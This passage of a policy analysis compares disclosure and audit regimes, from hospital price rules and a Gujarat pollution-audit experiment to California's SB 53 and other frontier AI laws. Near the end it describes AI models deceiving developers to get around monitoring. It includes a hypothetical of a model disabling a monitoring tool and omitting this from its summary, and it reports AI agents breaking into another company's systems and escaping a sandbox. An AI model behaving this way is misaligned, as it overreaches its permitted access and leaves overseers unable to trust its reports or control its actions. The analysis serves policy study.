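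Some sponsors reported everything the law required during the same period. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind new approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the law covered and for 10 of the 101 that it didn't.

This comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because ClinicalTrials.gov didn't accept results until 2008. The 41 trials are also unusual because their sponsors were asking the FDA to approve a drug, and 78% of the results appeared within 30 days of the approval. Whether or not the FDA can fine it, a company that needs the agency's approval has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with it than a university running a trial for academic reasons.

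Unusually, the study's researchers could also see the results that sponsors had not published. Before the law, sponsors published all 72 trials with positive results. Of the 29 without positive results, they left ten unpublished and published seven in a misleading way. The economic models predict this selective silence. The law covered six trials without positive results, and sponsors published all six, one of them in a misleading way. Six is a small number, but the change is in the expected direction.

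Results on the registry aren't necessarily correct. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the registry and journal results of late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result differed. These discrepancies don't show which version was wrong or whether the difference mattered to patients, but they do mean that a careful reader shouldn't have relied on either figure without checking.

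### Hospital prices before and after the penalties rose

Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to post their prices online in two forms. One is a complete file that software can read, which includes the price negotiated with each insurer. The other is a list for patients, covering at least 300 services that they can book in advance. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule, at first set the fine for violations at $300 a day for every hospital, then raised it for most hospitals in January 2022.

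The new fine was $10 per bed per day, with a minimum of $300 and a maximum of $5,500. The daily fine stayed at $300 for a hospital with 20 beds, rose from $300 to $1,000 for one with 100 beds, and rose to $5,500, or about $2 million a year, for every hospital with 550 beds or more. Kong and Ji (2023) used this formula in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties* to estimate how much the fines mattered.

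They checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again in December 2022. The share with a file of negotiated prices rose from 70.4% to 87.7%. Large hospitals might have improved faster for other reasons, such as better computer systems, which is the main confounder. But in that case the improvement should have kept growing with size everywhere. It grew with the number of beds only between 31 and 550, where the fine grew too, and was flat among smaller and larger hospitals. (Only 186 hospitals had more than 550 beds, so the evidence at that end is thinner.)

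In the main estimate, each extra $1 million in possible yearly fines raised compliance by 5.9 percentage points. The average increase was about $401,000, which gives

0.401 × 5.9 ≈ 2.4 percentage points

That is about 13% of the total rise of 17.3 points. An alternative estimate that adjusts for the number of beds gives 10.5 points per $1 million, which would raise the share to about a quarter. Either way, most of the improvement would have happened at the old fine.

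Some of the remaining improvement may still be due to enforcement. CMS fined its first two hospitals a total of $1.2 million in June 2022, and the publicity may have scared other hospitals into complying. Kong and Ji's method compares hospitals whose fines rose by different amounts, so it can't detect an effect that was the same for all of them.

The results suggest that larger fines produce more filing, at least where firms can't easily claim that the law doesn't apply to them. Hospitals can't exempt themselves by changing a weight in a formula. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that no single dataset identifies the hospitals that must comply. But this uncertainty is small compared with New York's, where the share of employers covered could be 5% or 50%.

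### Several compliance rates for the same rule

Kong and Ji counted a hospital as compliant if it posted a file with negotiated prices. Stricter tests produced much lower figures. KFF Health News' *A Progress Check on Hospital Price Transparency* describes CMS's samples of 235 hospitals in 2021 and 600 in 2022, in which hospitals had to post both the file and a price list for patients. The health department's inspector general tested 100 hospitals against the rule's detailed requirements and reported the results in *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*. The campaign group PatientRightsAdvocate.org applies a still stricter test, and published its latest count in *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026).

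| Count | Date | Test | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMS | February 2021 | File and patient list | 27% |
| Kong and Ji | December 2021 | File with negotiated prices | 70% |
| CMS | November 2022 | File and patient list | 70% |
| Kong and Ji | December 2022 | File with negotiated prices | 88% |
| HHS OIG | January to March 2023 | Detailed requirements for both | 54% (estimate) |
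| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | Early 2023 | Every requirement, as the group reads them | 24.5% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | September 2026 | Every requirement, as the group reads them | 49.4% |

Estimates of hospitals' compliance rate between November 2022 and early 2023 ranged from 24.5% to 88%. Kong and Ji think some low estimates are mistakes, because a searcher who doesn't find a file can't be sure that it doesn't exist. Missed files can't explain the whole range, because many hospitals had posted something that fell short of the rule.

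The inspector general's figures imply that about one in ten hospitals in the three largest hospital systems broke the rule, compared with nearly half of the rest. Of the 100 hospitals it tested, 37 failed, but it estimated that 46% of all hospitals were breaking the rule. Advisory Board (2024) explains that 30 of the 100 belonged to the three largest systems, which run few of the country's hospitals. The published totals are consistent only if three of those 30 failed, along with 34 of the other 70.

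One response, which Kong and Ji call "quasi-compliance", is for a hospital to post prices where few people will find them. This protects it from a fine while revealing as little as possible. New York's employers can do something similar by putting an audit behind a drop-down menu.

CMS's checks did little to prevent this. From 2021 to 2023, it reviewed 1,746 hospitals, opened enforcement actions against 1,287 and fined 14. GAO found that CMS checked whether a file had the required kinds of prices but didn't routinely check whether the prices were accurate or complete. CMS had never fined a hospital for inaccurate prices. Officials said that they lacked the staff and that the law didn't require such checks. GAO suggested checking a random sample, or comparing hospitals' prices with the prices insurers must publish for the same services. The comparison would take little work because two parties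 with different interests report the same number.

Complaints also skewed enforcement toward large hospitals. They made up 14% of the hospitals covered by the rule but received 31% of the enforcement actions, and CMS officials thought the public was more likely to complain about them. The inspector general's figures suggest that hospitals in the biggest systems were the least likely to be breaking the rule.

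Enforcement became tougher in 2026. New rules required hospitals to attest to their data (Slater, 2026, *CMS, HHS Demand that Hospitals Post Prices or Face Penalties*), and CMS began enforcing them in April. By June, it had sent warnings or demands for a plan to more than 500 hospitals (Boak, 2026, *Trump administration warns more than 500 hospitals to provide more price information*). Only one hospital paid a fine in the first half of the year (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Hospital price transparency in 2026*).

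By September, PatientRightsAdvocate.org's compliance figure had risen to 49.4%, from 21% in its previous report. *More than half of hospitals still not fully compliant with price transparency* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) links this record figure to the stricter enforcement. That is plausible, since warnings also worked without fines in Britain, but the required content and format had changed too, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the warnings.

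The group's announcement, *New Report*, also says that only 18% of the hospitals gave prices in dollars for at least half of the items in their files. Many of the others posted formulas or percentages, which a patient can't turn into a bill. PatientRightsAdvocate.org campaigns for tougher rules, and the American Hospital Association, which has its own interest, has accused it of flawed analysis and pointed to CMS's higher figures. The two sides mostly disagree about what should count as compliance, and a patient who wants to know a price would probably prefer the stricter test.

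### Auditors in Gujarat

Unlike Local Law 144, none of these laws depends on an outside auditor. In New York, employers and vendors choose and pay the auditors who judge their tools. The one randomised test of that arrangement took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial plants.

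Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the regulator. Before the experiment, each plant hired its own auditor. The state had several safeguards on paper. For example, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could be struck off for filing a false report.

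Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them at random into a new system with four parts:

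1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

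Near the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking too clean. They put 73% of plants in that range, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

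| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that filed an audit, 2009 | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that filed an audit, 2010 | 64% | 70% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned and paid centrally, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new system.

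Filing barely changed. The differences between the two groups in the table are small enough to be due to chance, and about 30% of plants filed nothing even though the law allowed the state to close them and cut off their water and electricity. Duflo and colleagues note that plants which don't file usually claim the rule doesn't cover them. New York's employers make the same claim.

In 2010, about 64% of plants in the old system filed, and about 71% of their readings were free of false compliance. Multiplying these shares gives a combined figure of about 45%, compared with 67% in the new system. The comparison is only approximate because it mixes plants with readings. All of the reliable improvement came from more accurate readings.

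Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate comes from a separate survey about six months after the last audits, which measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. This fits how the regulator punishes plants. It rarely closes one for a small excess, but it issued closure notices or cut off utilities in more than 70% of the actions it took on readings above ten times the limit. Part of the estimated effect also comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings,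 the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Random assignment to the two systems rules out most confounders, but each plant got either all four changes or none. The experiment therefore shows that the package works, but not which changes were responsible. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few per group to measure any effect precisely.

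The researchers also doubted that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditor, they could look for a lenient one despite re-checks and a higher fee. If the state assigned auditors but let the fee stay below cost, the auditors would still skip measurements. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and invent the readings as before.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some, weaker evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the new system fell through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reports in the old system stayed flat. Real pollution is unlikely to have risen just then, so the bonus probably made auditors more honest. But this is a comparison over time, and anything else that changed for these auditors in early 2010 could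 have contributed.

The study tested the four changes only as a package, so it doesn't show that random assignment or central payment alone fixes audits, or that a law adopting just one of the four would work.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The Gujarat system depends on repeatable measurements. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team using the same equipment could get a comparable reading. Without repeatable measurements, the regulator couldn't have judged a reading false or paid auditors for accuracy. British employers also calculate pay gaps with a set formula, and a hospital's price is a number in a contract.

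New York's bias audits can also be partly re-checked, because a second auditor with the same records should get the same impact ratios. But a re-check would be less conclusive than it was in Gujarat, because auditors can reasonably disagree about which records to use.

Catastrophic risk from an advanced AI model has no agreed unit and no legal limit. Two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about how dangerous the same model is. If a regulator paid each evaluator according to how closely their assessment matched the other's, each would have a reason to guess the other's opinion. If frontier developers had to be audited, a regulator could still assign auditors at random and pay them centrally, but paying for accuracy would work only for narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described.

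The market for frontier AI audits is also different. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified for the same routine work, so the researchers could swap one for another. There are few frontier developers, and an auditor may need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's business. That would help, but a long relationship gives an auditor more reason to please the client.

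New York also lacks the consequences that made honest audits matter in Gujarat, where about a tenth of the plants had their water or power cut off at least once in the year before the study. An employer in New York can publish a terrible ratio and keep using its tool. The Gujarat reform made audits more honest but didn't get more plants to file them. In New York, assigning auditors might even reduce the number of published audits, because an employer that expects an honest bad result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

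## What the frontier AI laws require and whom they cover

Outsiders can't tell whether New York City's hiring law covers an employer, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives a software score. Most laws on the most capable AI models start with numerical thresholds instead, such as the amount of computing used to build a model and its developer's revenue. Coverage under these thresholds is harder to dispute, so these laws should be less prone to null compliance, in which nobody outside a firm can tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation.

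California passed the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to hire outside auditors. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047, with transparency as its main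 means of keeping developers safe and accountable.

### The two thresholds in SB 53

The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions). The count includes any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

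These thresholds are much harder to escape than New York's test, because a developer would have to train a smaller model. Moving its AI work into a subsidiary would not get it below the revenue threshold, because the law includes affiliates' revenue. But the law uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

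The computing threshold is harder for outsiders to check. A common approximation for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations on 12 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁶ on 20 trillion, which is above it. Leading developers now seldom publish parameter or token counts, so an outsider may not be able to tell these two cases apart.

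*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows that outside estimates of whom a law covers can be wrong. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had training-compute estimates above 10²⁶ operations for only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. But Anthropic had already told California's legislators that the bill would govern developers "like Anthropic". Epoch's list presumably leaves out models whose developers have revealed too little for an estimate.

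The definition is also unclear about companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The result is a frontier model, because the statute counts the original training run towards the model's total. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and this company has used only a fifth of that amount. It is unclear whether the original run also counts towards the company's total. Business groups asked legislators to clarify who is responsible for a model that somebody else has modified.

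The threshold makes clear that the law covers the biggest companies, but leaves it unclear whether some developers near the threshold are covered. The law partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. The changes are meant to make the definitions verifiable by people other than the developer, but only the legislature can adopt them.

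A clear threshold can still leave out risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They quoted the governor's experts, who had warned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The trade groups had an interest in weakening a law aimed at their largest members, but their point is sound because, as training becomes more efficient, models can become more dangerous while using less computing.

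### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the parameters of the finished model) from theft. California doesn't set a minimum standard for any of the ten.

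The developer must follow its own framework and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This makes its promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague ones. A developer that promises to run a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test once, while one that promises to test "where appropriate" will seldom be found in violation.

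Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It could comply with that last requirement by reporting that they were not involved at all, much as a British company can comply with the Modern Slavery Act by stating that it has done nothing.

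Developers send other information confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

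The state's public records law doesn't apply to these filings. From January 2027, the office will instead produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. If the first report shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred or some went unreported.

SB 53 has two safeguards against developers that mislead the state or the public. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

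This protection matters because employees are among the few people who can tell whether a developer's public account is true. It doesn't cover outside testers and auditors, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

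### How the other laws compare

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

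The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also dropped a separate test based on training costs above $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

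Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, manage their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, and the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers that don't sign the code still have to comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
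| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California | Frontier developers and the evaluators who assess them | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
| What is filed, and where | Framework and transparency reports on the developer's website; incidents and internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework and transparency reports published; incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework published; incidents to the authorities | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, with summaries published where necessary |
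| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Attorney General; no compulsory audit | The new office and the Attorney General; no compulsory audit | Compulsory independent evaluators | AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |

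The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers far more models. CSIS counted about 15 models between the two thresholds. The AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers risky, while California would need a new statute to do so.

Penalties differ even more. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million. New York's legislators had originally approved up to $10 million and $30 million, and an earlier version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million, so both states cut their maximums by 90%. The EU's AI Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum could be $600 million, while California's would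 be less than half an hour's revenue.

The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called California's maximum fine of $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a mistake. Since the fine depends on severity, a court is unlikely to impose the maximum for a clerical error. A more serious concern is that the fine may not deter a deliberate violation. British employers report their pay gaps even though none has ever been fined, but disclosing a pay gap is much less damaging than disclosing evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

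### What developers judge for themselves

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk numerically, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

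But the numbers measure only the size of the harm. The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to such an event, and it sets no minimum probability. Suppose two developers each estimate a one in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone cause a mass poisoning. One could consider the risk material and delay the release, while the other could consider it negligible and go ahead. Both could comply with the law if they followed their own frameworks and described their reasoning honestly.

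Developers have further discretion because the definition excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form" from another source. A model might combine steps from 20 published papers into one clear set of instructions. Each step was already public, but a would-be attacker may have lacked the combination. The developer is the first to decide whether the exclusion applies.

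The definition of a critical safety incident leaves less to judgement, at least once somebody has been hurt. It has four parts:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

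A developer would find it hard to argue that a death falls outside the reporting rules, although it might dispute the cause. The larger gap concerns events that haven't yet hurt anyone. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, California wouldn't require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California's legislators deliberately limited some categories of incident to events that cause harm, to reduce opposition to the bill.

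The part about deception could provide the earliest warning because it doesn't require harm, but it also gives the developer the most discretion. Suppose a model turns off a monitoring tool while doing routine programming inside the company, then doesn't mention this in its summary. The developer has to decide whether that was deception or a mistake, and whether it shows a materially higher risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they would be unlikely to learn of this one.

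A developer may redact its published documents where "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. But it doesn't have to send that version to the state, so nobody routinely checks whether the redactions were necessary. New York's original bill would have given two state agencies access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

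Companies have good reasons for some redactions, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the business groups wanted to remove the duty to justify redactions. Readers would then have been unable to tell whether a redaction protected security or hid an embarrassing result.

Because SB 53 uses numerical thresholds, a large developer can't plausibly deny that the law applies to it. But it can still narrow its obligations later by deciding that a risk isn't material, that an event wasn't an incident or that a finding is a trade secret. Each decision can shorten a disclosure or remove the need for one, and outsiders will rarely have the information to challenge it.

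### The audit duty that California dropped

An outside auditor could check some of these decisions, and SB 53 nearly required one. CSIS reports that legislators added the requirement in July 2025. That draft would have required large developers to have their compliance independently audited from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in amendments of 5 September, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

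The Assembly committee said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the fines and removed the risk assessments for internal use from public view. The committee noted that the audit requirement had been consistent with the report by the governor's experts, which emphasized independent evaluation.

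New York's bill changed in the same way. The original version required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety protocol, with a published summary. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and that the final text omits it. Illinois kept compulsory evaluation despite industry opposition.

The record contains little about why opponents disliked the audit duty in SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote their letter after legislators had removed the duty, and the letter didn't mention it. Their reasons are clearer from later disputes. In 2026 the software trade group BSA called a state system for AI verifiers "premature". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA argued national and international AI standards were still developing. In Europe, companies objected that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI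 Act. The final code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The argument about standards is the strongest of these, because catastrophic risk, unlike factory smoke, has no legal limit. Even Anthropic, which favoured outside testing, wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious what standards a model should have to meet, and that building a trial system was the way to find out. But the dropped duty covered only compliance with SB 53, which an auditor could check against the developer's own framework.

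Supporters of audits argue that developers have too much at stake to assess themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, says companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The risks have also become less hypothetical since 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had backed SB 53, which didn't require audits, and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates.

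Anthropic's argument is more credible because it would have to pay for such tests itself, although its competitors would have to pay too. Its proposal goes further than the duty California dropped. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish their own review, which would cover whether the redactions were appropriate. This published review would fill one of the main gaps in SB 53.

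### Rules for auditors that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. Neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates a class of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how to choose these organisations and when to remove them. The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The law states that developers don't have to hire one. If a developer hires one and someone later sues over harm from its model, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

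An assessor may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying for a favorable result, but not from choosing a lenient assessor or dropping a strict one the following year, two of the problems the Gujarat experiment tried to fix. Assessors must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found.

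An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more demanding standards for AI systems. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the standards, a change BSA welcomed. California will therefore approve assessors without specifying what makes an AI system safe.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency that runs the register, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor. This is an improvement on Local Law 144, which has no such register. But California's auditors will give their reports to the client, and the summary mentions no duty to publish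 them.

Legislators also weakened the rules on auditor independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a leading AI company could still have a reason to audit it leniently.

According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state to recognise independent AI verifiers, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Newsom's office called the two laws the first of their kind in the country. SB 1119, passed in the same session, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, but California does not require an outside check on whether frontier developers have followed their own plans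 for preventing a catastrophe.

In June 2026, an executive order set up a framework for AI companies to give the federal government access to their models before release, but CSIS notes that participation is voluntary. At the end of September, leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach that WilmerHale describes as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. It assesses the models' capabilities and the national security implications of those capabilities, unlike the compliance audit that California dropped.

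### The case for trusting developers first

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest defence of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed law may soon be out of date, but that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Developers know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and makes them disclose what they are doing. Government can then verify their claims and write better rules later.

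This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that SB 53 sets no standards, because a standard written in 2025 might already be obsolete. SB 53's weakness is verification. It lets the state receive reports and sue over violations, but it doesn't provide for inspections or require developers to let officials test their models. The state would therefore have to verify most claims using information the developers selected.

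The report's contributors know the subject well, but their close ties to the law and the industry mean they are partly judging their own work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group of experts whose approach the report defends, and has since moved from Carnegie to Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

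CSIS is more critical of what the laws contain, though it also sees them as a useful basis for a federal law. It finds that strict proposals have failed while those that match what companies already do have passed, and it calls the most widely supported measures a "minimum common denominator". It cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

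In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic agreed that the law would formalise what many leading developers already did, but argued that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with competitors. A rule that only preserves current practice can still be valuable if that practice would otherwise get worse, though it does less for the public where current practice is already poor.

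Carnegie wants California to go beyond the present law by building up outside evaluation, making sure the state learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. Legislators scaled back SB 53 in the first two areas in September 2025.

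## The first year of frontier disclosure in practice

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and its first year has gone differently from Local Law 144's. At least two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published accounts of how they manage catastrophic risk. An outside group has already used one of these documents to accuse the developer that published it of breaking the law. The most obvious gap so far is in incident reporting. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, a state official said the law didn't require a report.

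### Frameworks and transparency reports

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's main document is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models into risk categories and sets safeguards for them. OpenAI also publishes a safety report, called a system card, with its major models. Developers can use a system card to make the disclosures the law requires for each new frontier model.

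The safety frameworks published under SB 53 are weak evidence that the law changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a voluntary safety policy by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, so counting frameworks in 2026 would overstate the law's effect. Better evidence would come from developers that had no framework before the law, or from changes to the older frameworks after breaking them became illegal.

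Anthropic wrote its compliance framework as a separate document from its voluntary policy. A developer with two documents could put ambitious promises in the voluntary one and more cautious ones in the one the state can enforce. Only a clause-by-clause comparison would show whether Anthropic has done this. SB 53 would still apply in part to the voluntary document, because it also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

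California has no public register of large frontier developers, so anyone calculating a compliance rate has to work out which companies the law covers and then check their websites. This is still far easier than in New York City, because only a handful of companies worldwide could qualify.

Independent scores of how fully each developer has complied with SB 53 are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, but its AI Safety Index covers their handling of risk in general, so its grades don't measure compliance with the law. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, reports one finding from the index that is relevant to the law, which is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain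 danger points.

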